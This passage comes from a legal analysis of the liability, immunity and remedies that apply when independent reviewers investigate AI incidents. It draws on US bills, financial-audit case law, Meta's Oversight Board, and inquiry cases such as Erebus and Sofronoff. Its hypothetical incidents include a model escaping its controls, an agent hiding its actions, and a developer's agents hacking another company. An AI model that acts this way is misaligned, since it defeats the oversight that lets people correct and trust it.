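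The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review points out that it has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor or whether anyone must publish the results. None of its four commitments deals with the auditor's liability, so an auditor would have to rely on ordinary law and its contract with the developer. The accord does help the auditor by sending audit reports to a committee of the company's directors. Criticism harms a manager less when only a few directors read it than when it appears on a public website, and the directors' need for the information supports a qualified privilege.

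Illinois is so far the only state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no clause on the auditor's liability. Its fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. The act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing legal remedies, so people can still sue an auditor for defamation or negligence.

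The act also makes the individual auditors easy to identify. Each report must list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must post a copy on its website. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details, but the act does not list privacy as a reason for redaction. The report must also assess how the developer has chosen and empowered the senior staff responsible for safety, which would be hard to do without discussing the safety manager. The manager could sue the auditors even though the developer posts the report, because they wrote it knowing that the developer would publish it.

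### Licensed verifiers in two federal proposals

Two proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further by giving some reviewers immunity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". In July, the sponsors put a revised version into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

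The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to have a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. An official at the Commerce Department could also order a report after a serious safety incident, and the verifier would then do much the same work as an incident review board.

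Both texts make a licensed verifier immune from claims for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Both borrow their definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the verifier must have intentionally acted for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk whose harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The claimant gets no discovery until the verifier has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. The June draft also requires an unusually detailed complaint and refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim, a phrase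 left over from the vaccine law. The draft's verification rules would expire after three years, a limit that the FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers drops.

This immunity is strong, but it does little for a reviewer who fears being sued by an angry developer. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a verifier wrongly concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of this kind, the act would require it to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The developer might lose a great deal of money, and the immunity would probably not stop it from suing, because no catastrophe would have occurred. But a verifier that had carelessly approved a model before a real catastrophe would be almost completely protected from lawsuits.

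The verifier therefore faces more legal risk from a false alarm than from a missed danger. The licensing rules, however, give it a good reason to report problems. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The rules do not help the verifier pay for a lawsuit over a problem it reports.

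The immunity clause also mentions only the verifier as an organization, so it may not protect the people who do the work. A lead partner must personally sign each report and certify that it is accurate and that the verifier has no conflicts of interest. The manager could sue that partner and argue that the immunity belongs to the verifier alone. Specialist subcontractors would "stand in the place of" the verifier, but the sentence that says so lists their duties and doesn't mention immunity. Naming the verifier's staff and subcontractors in the immunity clause would fix this.

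The FRONTIER Act would also require a larger group of developers to hire compliance auditors, much as Illinois does, but it gives these auditors no immunity. The sponsors may not have noticed that the act treats auditors and verifiers differently, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the verifiers' immunity. The summary confirms that the act is meant to override state laws such as the Illinois one, so one set of unprotected auditors might replace another.

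Verifiers would still have some defenses against defamation claims. Many American courts give an absolute privilege to statements that the law requires, and verifiers would have to report the weaknesses they found. In New York, however, *Stega* might limit this privilege to claims by people who could contest the report. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer 14 days to respond but gives the manager no role, so the manager might be able to sue where the developer could not. The privilege would not block claims for negligence or breach of contract.

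### Self-regulators and arbitrators

Courts have given absolute immunity to some private bodies that do a regulator's work. The best-known American examples are in the securities industry, where Congress lets private organizations, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), write rules for brokers and discipline those who break them. In *Austin Municipal Securities v. NASD* (1985), a federal appeals court applied the reasoning in *Butz* to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the main self-regulator for brokers. It held that NASD's disciplinary officers were immune because they did the work of judges or prosecutors and the people they disciplined could appeal.

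The immunity extends to some decisions made without a hearing. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), a company sued after NASD halted trading in its shares and removed them from the Nasdaq market during a public offering. The federal appeals court for California held that NASD was immune even if it had acted unfairly, because suspending trading was plainly a regulatory act. The court said this immunity would not cover NASD when it conducted its private business.

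*Weissman v. NASD* (2007) concerned that kind of business. Steven Weissman lost money on shares in WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. He alleged that NASD and Nasdaq had promoted the company in advertisements. Another federal appeals court let this part of his case continue, because advertising shares to increase trading served Nasdaq's own profits and was not a task Congress had delegated to it. Commercial and regulatory activities are not always so easy to separate. In *Standard Investment Chartered v. NASD* (2011), a third appeals court held that NASD was immune when it sought its members' votes for a merger with another regulator, because this was closely connected to its regulatory work.

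A licensed AI verifier could cite *Sparta* to claim immunity, since a federal official would license it and set the minimum requirements for its assessments. But the comparison is weak, because NASD could punish its members and the SEC could review its actions, whereas a verifier would only report and recommend. Verifiers would also compete for customers, and the developer would choose which one to hire. Even if a court granted immunity for the assessments, under *Weissman* it probably would not cover a sales brochure claiming that the models a verifier checked were safe.

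When two sides agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute, American courts give the arbitrator absolute immunity for the decision, much as they would a judge. The English Arbitration Act 1996 also gives arbitrators immunity, unless they act in bad faith.

A neutral expert does not become an arbitrator just by giving an opinion that two sides have agreed to accept. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman* (1975), a man had to sell his shares in a family company to his uncle at a price set by the company's auditors. A few months later the company went public, and the shares were worth about six times as much. The House of Lords held that he could sue the auditors for negligence, because nobody had submitted a dispute to them and asked them to decide it after hearing both sides. An AI reviewer who investigates an incident and reports a conclusion looks much more like those auditors than an arbitrator.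 A developer and a customer could appoint an arbitrator to decide who should pay for a breach, but the manager would not be a party to that agreement.

### Why auditors remain liable

Financial auditors are probably the closest model for AI auditors, because the company they examine usually pays them and outsiders rely on their reports. Financial auditors have no general immunity. A company can sue its auditor for careless work, although courts limit claims by other people who lose money.

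In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court let the lender sue the firm for fraud but not for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that allowing negligence claims could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that only the client can sue for a negligent audit, though people whom the auditor specifically intended to influence may have a claim for misrepresentation. In England, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) prevents most investors from suing a company's auditors over its annual accounts.

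These limits apply mainly to financial losses. People who are physically injured may have a better claim against whoever approved the product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman slipped in a new pair of shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A state appeals court let her sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, because Hearst had invited shoppers to rely on its judgment. An auditor who let an AI developer advertise a favorable report might face a similar claim from someone the model injured.

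English courts have been more protective of safety inspectors, at least when only property is at stake. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a private ship inspector allowed a cracked vessel to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo a few days later. The House of Lords held that the cargo owners could not sue the inspector's employer, a nonprofit society, partly because such societies promote safety at sea and might avoid risky work if they were liable.

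Unlike an independent board, an AI auditor has a contract with the developer and normally owes the developer reasonable care. If the auditor misread the logs and wrongly reported that a model had escaped its controls, the developer could sue for negligence or breach of contract without alleging malice. The developer would still have to prove that the mistake caused its losses, and courts might not let it use these claims to avoid the free speech protections that apply to defamation.

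A developer that agrees to publication of an auditor's report usually can't sue for defamation over statements within the scope of that agreement, but a manager blamed in the report has not agreed to anything and can sue. The manager could then use the auditor's fee as evidence, arguing, for example, that the auditor blamed one employee to protect the executives who would decide whether to hire the firm again.

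Complete immunity would be hard to justify for an auditor paid by the developer, because the possibility of a lawsuit gives the auditor a reason to be careful and outsiders a reason to trust the report. Protection against claims over honest criticism would be easier to justify, because it would reduce the developer's power over the auditor without excusing an auditor who missed an obvious danger.

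### Releases, indemnities and insurance

Without a statute, private reviewers have to arrange protection by contract. The simplest way is a release, in which the developer promises not to sue over the review. It should name the individual reviewers as well as their firm, so that the individuals can enforce it themselves.

Courts will not enforce every release. California law does not let people escape responsibility in advance for fraud or deliberate harm, and its courts often refuse to excuse gross negligence. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and allows it to exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. More fundamentally, a release binds only the people who agree to it. A developer could ask its senior staff to sign one before an investigation begins,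 but a judge might doubt that they had a real choice. No one could collect signatures from everybody a model might harm.

An indemnity from the developer can help with claims by people who have not signed any agreement, but its value depends on the developer's ability and willingness to pay. The contract should require the developer to pay legal bills as they arrive. Otherwise, a reviewer may have to fund years of litigation before recovering anything. Most indemnities exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which the manager is likely to allege.

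An indemnity from the developer may also damage the reviewer's independence. The SEC does not regard financial auditors as independent if the client has agreed to indemnify them for their own negligence. Britain's Companies Act 2006 generally makes such promises void for company auditors, although shareholders can approve a fair limit on the auditor's liability and the company can pay the costs of a successful defense. The Illinois act bars an AI auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it is unclear whether an indemnity would count. A fund paid for by all developers and run by independent trustees would give reviewers similar protection without making them depend on the company they were reviewing.

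Insurance avoids much of this difficulty, but a reviewer may need more than one policy. Professional liability insurance usually covers careless work, while media liability insurance covers defamation. Neither normally pays for deliberate wrongs. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a panel that disbands after publishing its report needs extra cover for later suits. Legal fees often count toward the policy's limit, which leaves less for damages.

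Unpaid reviewers in the United States may also be able to rely on the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which protects volunteers against claims for ordinary negligence. This could help them if the manager sues for defamation, because the manager may have to prove only negligence. But the act does not cover anyone who works for an auditing firm or receives more than $500 a year beyond expenses, so it excludes salaried researchers at a nonprofit like METR. It also does not protect the nonprofit itself, and a state can opt out for cases in which everyone involved is from that state.

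| Protection | Suit by the developer | Suit by the manager | Suit by injured customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release signed by the developer | Usually ends claims over honest mistakes | No effect | No effect |
| Indemnity from the developer | Little use unless it clearly covers the developer's own claims | Pays costs and damages, except for deliberate wrongs | Pays if the developer is still solvent |
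| Insurance | Pays up to the limit for honest mistakes | Pays only if the policy covers defamation | May run out after a major incident |
| Volunteer Protection Act | Protects unpaid volunteers who were merely careless | Same | Same |

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known panel that a technology company has created to review its own decisions. Its members, who include lawyers, academics and journalists, decide whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and its other services. Meta structured the board to avoid directly employing its members. The board's charter provides for an independent, irrevocable trust (Oversight Board, 2023). Under the bylaws, the trust created a limited liability company (LLC), which holds the contracts with board members and hires the staff (Oversight Board, 2025). The trustees also manage the LLC, according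 to an earlier trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023).

This structure makes it difficult for Meta to punish a member for an unwelcome decision, but it does not protect the member against lawsuits. A member sued over a published decision would have to rely on ordinary legal defenses and any indemnity or insurance the LLC had agreed to provide. The LLC is a Delaware company, and Delaware law lets such companies indemnify people against almost any claim but leaves the terms to each company. Someone considering a similar AI panel should therefore pay more attention to the LLC agreement and their own contract than to the charter.

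The value of an indemnity would also depend on how much money the LLC had. Quartz (2026) reports that only half of the smaller portion of the board's 2028 funding had arrived by May 2026, while discussions about its future continued. An AI panel could avoid this risk by requiring its founders to set aside money for legal defense before its first investigation and keep it available for several years after the last.

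The board has tried to find work with AI companies, but Quartz reports that this would require changes to its legal documents and that Meta has not moved forward. The work would also carry different legal risks. The board's binding decisions mostly concern whether a post should stay online, and are closer to an arbitrator's rulings than an incident report would be. A report on an AI breach would have to explain who ignored a warning, and the person it named would have no contract with the panel, the trust or the LLC.

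## What a wrongly blamed company or person can still do

A safety manager who cannot get damages from a review body's members can still try to change a false finding before publication, ask a court to review it afterward, petition the board to correct it, or complain about a member's conduct. Changing the finding before publication usually helps most, because many people who read the original report will never see a correction.

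### Notice of criticism

British inquiries usually warn people they intend to criticize and consider their answers before publishing. British lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In 1969 the government appointed two inspectors to investigate his company, Pergamon Press. Its directors refused to answer questions unless the inspectors promised to let them see and rebut the evidence against them. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that the directors could not insist on this or on transcripts of other witnesses' evidence. But the inspectors still had to act fairly. Lord Denning said they could "ruin reputations or careers" even though they decided nothing, so they had to give anyone they might condemn an outline of the accusation and a fair chance to answer it.

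The inspectors concluded that nobody could rely on Maxwell to run a public company properly. He sued, arguing that they should have shown him their provisional conclusions. In *Maxwell v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1974), the Court of Appeal ruled against him because the inspectors had already questioned him about the main points against him. The practice named after him often gives people more than the court said he was entitled to.

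For inquiries under the 2005 act, the Inquiry Rules 2006 require a warning letter to include the criticism, the facts that the chair thinks justify it, and the supporting evidence. An AI board might write to the manager that, according to the logs, the manager's account opened the alert at 2:14 p.m. and took no action. The manager might reply that three people shared the account, or that the alert did not mention internet access. The board could easily miss such facts if it had only the logs.

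Warning people of criticism and waiting for their replies can also cause long delays. The Iraq Inquiry finished its public hearings in February 2011 but did not publish its report until July 2016. Much of the delay came from an argument with the government over secret documents. But the inquiry's chair, John Chilcot, told the prime minister in January 2015 that people were responding to provisional criticisms, and he was still waiting for the last replies in late August. This stage took at least seven months. In 2014, a House of Lords committee had recommended replacing the detailed rules on warning letters with a general discretion for the chair.

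A deadline for comments would be simpler. In the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the Integrity Commission, which investigates corruption, must send its draft report to the people it concerns. They normally have six weeks to comment (Abraham 2025, *Sofronoff v ACT Integrity Commission*), and the commission must consider their comments before it publishes. Six weeks would be enough for most AI incidents if the board enclosed the relevant logs. The board should write to the manager and the developer separately, because the developer may be content for the report to blame an employee.

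American boards have more freedom. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the US Supreme Court let the federal Civil Rights Commission investigate voting officials without telling them who had complained or letting them cross-examine witnesses, because the commission only found facts. The NTSB invites companies with relevant expertise to take part in its investigations and lets them propose findings. Green and Pounian (2016) object in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial* that these companies are often potential defendants, while victims cannot take part. An AI board that copied this system would hear from the developer but perhaps not from the manager or the company that the developer's agents had hacked.

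### The Erebus inquiry

On November 28, 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica struck Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The government's chief accident inspector mainly blamed the pilots for flying low in poor visibility. The government then appointed Peter Mahon, a High Court judge, to lead a royal commission, and he reached a different conclusion. Airline staff had changed the route in the plane's navigation computer shortly before the flight without telling the crew. The pilots thought they were flying down a wide, flat sound, but the plane was heading for the mountain.

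Mahon also accused the airline's management of covering this up. In his April 1981 report, he described "a pre-determined plan of deception" and said he had listened to "an orchestrated litany of lies". He ordered the airline to pay $150,000 toward the cost of the inquiry, according to Papers Past's *Mahon appeal will begin tomorrow*. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, publicly challenged him to name the liars, as erebus.co.nz's *Legal process* recounts, and the airline's chief executive, Morrie Davis, resigned.

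The airline, Davis and another executive, Ian Gemmell, asked New Zealand's Court of Appeal to set aside the accusations. They could not ask the court to reconsider the causes of the crash, according to erebus.co.nz's *Court of Appeal Judgement*. In its judgment, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, the court held that Mahon had no authority to find that there was a conspiracy and had reached that finding unfairly. It also quashed the costs order. Mahon resigned as a judge and appealed to the Privy Council in London.

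In *Mahon v. Air New Zealand* (1984), the Privy Council ruled against Mahon because he had broken two rules of natural justice. An investigator must base a finding on evidence that logically tends to prove it, and must give anyone the finding would damage a chance to offer evidence against it. Mahon had never told the executives that he suspected them of an organized conspiracy, so they had no reason to offer evidence against one. The evidence did show "inexcusable blunders", according to erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement*, and some executive pilots had given partly false testimony about what they knew of flights below 6,000 feet. But the judges found no evidence that anyone had coordinated the false testimony. They praised Mahon's work over 75 days of hearings and attributed much of the problem to time pressure.

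The courts quashed the costs order against the airline but never formally set aside the passages about deception, which remain in the official report (Lawlink, 2020). Many New Zealanders still know the report's phrase "litany of lies".

An AI board could easily make Mahon's mistake. Suppose it warns several managers that it will criticize them for missing an alert, then begins to suspect from their answers that they agreed on a false story. Concealment is a different accusation from carelessness, so the board would need to write to them again, even if this delayed the report.

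### Court review in Australia, Canada and Britain

*Ainsworth v. Criminal Justice Commission* (1992) shows how little a court may be able to do about a report, even when the investigators were plainly unfair. The Ainsworth companies made gaming machines and wanted to sell them in Queensland. The state's Criminal Justice Commission recommended in a report to parliament that the state keep the companies out of the industry, without first telling them it was considering this. The High Court of Australia held that the commission should have heard from the companies because the report could damage their business reputation. But the report had no legal effect that the court could quash, so the court instead declared that the commission had treated the companies unfairly.

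A manager who won such a declaration could show it to future employers, but the original report might stay online unchanged. The declaration would not establish whether the finding was true, because a judge reviewing a report normally asks only whether the investigators acted lawfully. If the board had denied the manager a hearing, it could hold one and then publish the same finding again.

Applicants often fail to win even this much. Gladys Berejiklian, a former premier of New South Wales, lost her challenge to an anti-corruption commission's findings by two votes to one. Varga's *Gladys Berejiklian fails in legal bid to overturn corruption findings* reports that the dissenting judge thought the commission had exceeded its powers by delegating to a consultant while preparing the report. That was only a dissent, but an AI board that lets outside experts write its findings could face the same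 argument.

A court can also overturn a decision because a member communicated with someone excluded from the case. In November 2026 the New South Wales Court of Appeal quashed a decision of the state's Judicial Commission, which handles complaints against judges. According to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Court of Appeal quashes Judicial Commission decision over apprehended bias* (2026), the problem was that a chief judge excluded from the matter and a member of the commission had communicated. If a member of an AI board stepped aside because of ties to a competitor but kept discussing the case with colleagues, the developer might have similar grounds to challenge the decision.

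Legislatures may not be able to rule out judicial review. Canada's Conflict of Interest Act barred most court challenges to the federal ethics commissioner's decisions. On July 30, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held the bar unconstitutional, because the constitution guarantees that courts can check whether officials have stayed within their powers, as The Canadian Press' *Judicial review of ethics ruling in Trudeau case can proceed* (2026) explains. The government had argued that political oversight of the commissioner was enough, but Parliament had no way to test whether the commissioner's findings were lawful, according to Mondaq's *Democracy Organization Wins Right To Judicially Review Ethics Commissioner Report*. A watchdog group had sought the review after the commissioner cleared Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, so an AI board might also face challenges from people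 who think it was too easy on a developer.

In Britain, someone who wants to challenge an inquiry's report must apply promptly, and within three months. For most other decisions by a statutory inquiry, the limit is 14 days. They can also go to court to stop publication. PHSO's *High Court refuses Charity Commission judicial review challenge* describes how the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sued to stop PHSO, an ombudsman, from sending Parliament two critical reports. The ombudsman had decided to send them in March 2025, but they reached Parliament only in September. In March 2026 a judge refused to let the case proceed, calling it academic and legally unarguable. A developer could try the same tactic against an AI board, and even a hopeless case might delay publication.

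### American courts and petitions to the board

American courts are much less willing to review an accident report. In April 2006 a small plane crashed, killing its pilot, Georgina Joshi, and four other Indiana University students. The NTSB found that she had most likely caused the crash. Her father, Yatish Joshi, collected new evidence and petitioned the NTSB to reconsider, but it refused, so he went to court.

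In *Joshi v. NTSB*, Griffith (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the father's challenge to the NTSB's accident reports and its refusal to reconsider them. The U.S. Code allows review of a "final order" of the NTSB, and Griffith held that neither counted as one because the reports had no legal consequences. According to another appeals court's opinion, available from Justia, harm to Joshi's reputation, finances or feelings made no difference. Kiernan (2015), in *NTSB Accident Report Not Subject to Judicial Review*, accepts that an agency can cause people pain without a court being able to help them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

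Nobody can use an NTSB report in a damages suit, so the report has fewer legal consequences, which weakens the case for court review. A developer might welcome the same rule for an AI board's reports because customers who sued it for damages could not use them. But the rule would also weaken the developer's argument that a court should review the report.

The remaining option is to petition the board. Under NTSB regulations, a participant in the investigation or anyone with a direct interest in it can ask the NTSB to reconsider, but must offer new evidence or show that a finding is wrong. The main weakness is that the NTSB judges its own work. Harvey Gibson, an airline captain, regained control of a Boeing 727 after it rolled over and dived in 1979, and the NTSB blamed his crew for the dive. It later denied a petition to reconsider, and in *Gibson v. NTSB* (1997) a federal appeals court refused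 to review the denial. An AI board could make petitions more useful by sending them to experts who had not worked on the original report and by posting its answer next to that report.

The Information Quality Act of 2000 allows another kind of petition by requiring federal agencies to have a procedure for correcting inaccurate information they publish. But in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gave the petitioners no right they could enforce in court.

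The manager could try to avoid these obstacles by arguing that the board had violated the Constitution, but *Paul v. Davis* (1976) would usually defeat this claim. In 1972 the police in Louisville, Kentucky, gave hundreds of merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters". One was Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested for shoplifting but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. Davis argued that the police had damaged his reputation without due process of law. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that reputation alone is not the kind of "liberty" or "property" that the due process clause protects.

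The court distinguished an earlier case in which officials had posted a woman's name as an excessive drinker, because the posting also made it illegal to sell her alcohol. Lower courts call this combination of damaged reputation and lost legal right "stigma-plus". If a board's finding automatically barred the manager from working on federal AI contracts, the manager might have a constitutional right to a hearing. Losing job offers because employers had read the report would not normally be enough. If a regulator relied on a report to suspend a model, the developer could probably challenge the suspension and dispute the report's reasoning in that case.

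### *Fayed v. United Kingdom*

European human rights law protects reputation more than the American Constitution does, but it still allows a government to block defamation suits over an official investigation. In 1985 Mohamed Al Fayed and two of his brothers bought House of Fraser, which owned the London department store Harrods. Government-appointed inspectors investigated the takeover and concluded that the brothers had dishonestly misrepresented their origins, wealth and business interests. The government published their report in March 1990. The authorities decided not to prosecute, so the brothers had no criminal trial at which to contest the findings.

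A defamation suit would also have failed because privilege would have been an effective defense (Liddy, 1993, *Concurring Opinion of Mrs. J. Liddy*). The brothers complained that the British government had denied them their right to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

In *Fayed v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1994) unanimously ruled against the Fayed brothers. It held that the inspectors had not determined the brothers' right to a good reputation, because they had only investigated and not settled a legal dispute. Requiring full court procedures for such investigations would have made it much harder to regulate large companies. The court then considered whether the obstacles to a lawsuit were proportionate. The public had an interest in the proper supervision of public companies (Tan, 1994, *Law Report*), and inspectors needed some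 freedom to report honestly. The inspectors also had to act fairly, and the brothers could ask a British court to review their conduct. The court also thought that people who run large public companies must tolerate more criticism than private individuals.

At an earlier stage of the case, one member of the European Commission of Human Rights had disagreed, and Marxer (1993) gave his reasons in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. B. Marxer*. He thought that Britain had violated the brothers' rights both by publishing the report and by leaving them unable to sue over it. This objection has some force, because judicial review would not have let the brothers prove that the inspectors were wrong. But if the brothers could have demanded a full trial of every damaging finding, the inspectors might never have finished their work.

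A British AI board could rely on *Fayed* against a developer or its chief executive if the board had given them notice of its criticism and a court could review the board's conduct. The case would help less against a mid-level manager, who has not chosen a public role, and even less if the board had not given the manager a chance to respond.

### Discipline and the Sofronoff inquiry

Disciplinary action targets the member rather than the report. In 2023 the Australian Capital Territory government appointed Walter Sofronoff, a retired president of Queensland's appeals court, to examine how its justice agencies had handled the prosecution of Bruce Lehrmann, a former political staffer accused of raping a colleague. Lehrmann's 2022 trial had ended without a verdict because of juror misconduct.

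In his report, Sofronoff severely criticized Shane Drumgold, the territory's chief prosecutor. According to Lawyers Weekly, he sent the report to Janet Albrechtsen, a journalist at *The Australian*, about an hour after sending it to the chief minister. A journalist at the public broadcaster ABC also received it early. The Nightly's *Head of Lehrmann criminal inquiry Walter Sofronoff found to have committed* reports that Sofronoff and Albrechtsen had 273 interactions during the seven-month inquiry, including a private lunch, and that he sent her confidential documents. Sofronoff said he wanted journalists to understand the report and describe it accurately.

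Drumgold asked the territory's Supreme Court to review the findings. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Parliamentary Privilege and Integrity Commission Findings in Sofronoff v ACT Integrity Commission* (2025), the judge held in March 2024 that a fair-minded observer might think Albrechtsen's views had influenced Sofronoff. The ACT Government notes that the court made three declarations in Drumgold's favor. But The New Daily (2025) reports that the court upheld most of the findings he had challenged, so the case only partly cleared his name.

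The Integrity Commission then investigated Sofronoff himself. In March 2025 it found that he had disclosed confidential material in breach of the territory's inquiries law, dishonestly concealed this and not acted impartially. QLS Proctor (2025) reports that it rejected his claim to have acted in the public interest and found that he had not acted in good faith. It classified his actions as "serious corrupt conduct". The commission can refer cases to prosecutors but does not impose penalties, so the immediate sanction was publicity.

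Sofronoff now had to use the same remedies as anyone else blamed in an official report. He asked the Federal Court to review the commission's findings. The speaker of the territory's legislature argued that parliamentary privilege prevented the court from examining the commission's report. Abraham rejected this, pointing out that it would have stopped Sofronoff from correcting a mistake the commission had already admitted, which was its conclusion that his conduct could amount to contempt. On December 11, 2025, however, she held that this mistake was not material and dismissed his case. Neilson (2025), in *Walter Sofronoff fails to overturn corruption findings*, reports that he had not established a jurisdictional error, meaning a legal mistake serious enough to make the findings invalid.

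In February 2026 Abraham ordered Sofronoff to pay the commission's legal costs for the main hearing. Sofronoff had already appealed, according to *Sofronoff takes challenge to integrity commission findings to appeals court* (Caulfield, 2026). The Federal Court of Australia's (2026) list of appeal judgments included no decision on the case as of early July, and the December ruling appears to be the latest on the findings themselves.

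This is a strong deterrent for someone like Sofronoff, who had spent a career building a reputation as a lawyer and judge, but it would be weaker for many AI experts. A lawyer who misbehaves on an inquiry may also have to answer to a professional regulator, while AI researchers do not need a license to work and have no comparable regulator. The terms of their appointment would therefore have to include rules on leaks and conflicts of interest, with penalties for breaking them.

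A government can also remove a member during an inquiry. Under Britain's 2005 act, a minister can do this for misconduct or for a close connection with an interested party, but must first consult the chair and consider the member's response. Those conditions matter because governments can remove members who have done nothing wrong. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025 while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies.

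### Correction, compensation and deterrence

Compensation is the hardest of the three to get. In Fiji, for example, a judge declared an inquiry's report void in August 2026 because the commissioner appeared biased, had denied the people he criticized a fair hearing and had made irrational findings about them. Those people included a former attorney general and the former head of the country's anti-corruption commission. The judge accepted that publication had seriously harmed their careers, reputations and family relationships, but in October he refused them damages because he found little support for such awards in other common law countries, according to Fiji Sun's *Court denies damages despite finding COI report caused harm* (2026). They received 60 percent of their legal costs, about 361,000 Fijian dollars in total, and the judge left open a separate constitutional claim.

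In the United States, a person harmed by a leak may have a better claim than one harmed by the official report. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents sue a federal agency that deliberately discloses certain personal records without permission. Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom officials publicly linked to the 2001 anthrax attacks, sued over leaks about him and settled with the government in 2008 for about $5.8 million, and the authorities later cleared him. A manager could bring a similar claim if a federal board leaked their personnel file, but probably not over a false finding in a report that the law required the board to publish.

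| Remedy | Corrects the record? | Compensates? | Deters misconduct by members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of criticism | Yes, if the board accepts the answer | No | Somewhat, because members must justify each criticism in advance |
| Court review outside the US | Partly; the original words may remain | Usually only some legal costs | Yes, mainly for bias and unfair procedure |
| Petition to the board | Only if the board agrees | No | Very little |
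| US Privacy Act claim | No | Sometimes, for deliberate leaks | Somewhat, though the agency pays |
| Discipline or removal | No | No | Yes for deliberate misconduct, much less for carelessness |

An honest mistake by an American federal board would leave the manager in the worst position. The government would replace the members as defendant and owe nothing for defamation, and a court would probably refuse to review the report. Disciplining a member who had acted carefully would be unfair. The manager's best chance would be to correct the mistake before publication, but nothing in the Constitution clearly requires the board to allow that. A British manager could at least insist that a statutory inquiry send a warning letter, and could challenge the report in court if it didn't, but would probably get no money.

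## The arguments for absolute and for qualified protection

Supporters of absolute and of qualified protection agree that members of a review body should not be liable for honest mistakes. They disagree about whether courts should be able to look for dishonest members, because that means letting some suits against honest members go ahead. A safety manager whom a review body wrongly blames will seldom get compensation from anyone, and absolute protection removes one of the few ways to get it.

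### Motives and money

If protection depends on good faith, a judge must decide what the members were thinking, which is rarely possible without a trial. The US Supreme Court observed in *Harlow* that decisions that call for judgment reflect a person's experiences, values and emotions, and that there is often no clear end to the relevant evidence. It quoted a 1979 opinion by Judge Gerhard Gesell, who warned that a sentence in a casual document, or two people's different memories of a conversation, could be enough to force a trial. An AI board would produce plenty of both kinds of evidence. Its members would argue in chat messages about whether an agent had hidden its actions, and a lawyer could present any joke about the developer as evidence of spite.

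The best reply is that judges can limit the search for evidence of a bad motive. In *Crawford-El v. Britton* (1998), a prisoner accused a prison officer of misdirecting his belongings to punish him for talking to reporters. An appeals court had required clear and convincing proof of her motive. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement by five votes to four, holding that fairness to officials did not justify a special burden on people who allege a bad motive. Trial judges could instead demand specific facts at the start and restrict discovery. These powers protect an honest member less if the claimant already has an embarrassing email, and a judge may choose not to use them.

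Supporters of absolute protection also point to the difference in resources. A frontier developer can treat millions of dollars in legal fees as a business expense, while a part-time member may have only a salary and a house. The legal bills that X's critics ran up before any trial suggest that a developer can harm a member without winning. But this is mainly an argument for paying members' legal costs, which a government or an independent fund could do without protecting a member who lied. Payment still wouldn't restore the months members spent with lawyers, or any job they lost while the accusation was pending.

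### What a harsh finding costs the member

An accurate but harsh finding might prevent another breach, which would benefit a great many people. The member who writes it gets perhaps some professional credit, and bears the whole risk of a suit. A simple formula shows how each kind of protection changes that risk:

Expected loss = chance of suit × (defense cost + chance of losing × damages)

"Defense cost" here means what the member personally pays or loses, after any indemnity or insurance. The table applies the formula to a member who has honestly and correctly blamed a developer. The figures are illustrative and assume that a full defense costs $500,000, an early dismissal costs $50,000, and a member who loses must pay $1 million.

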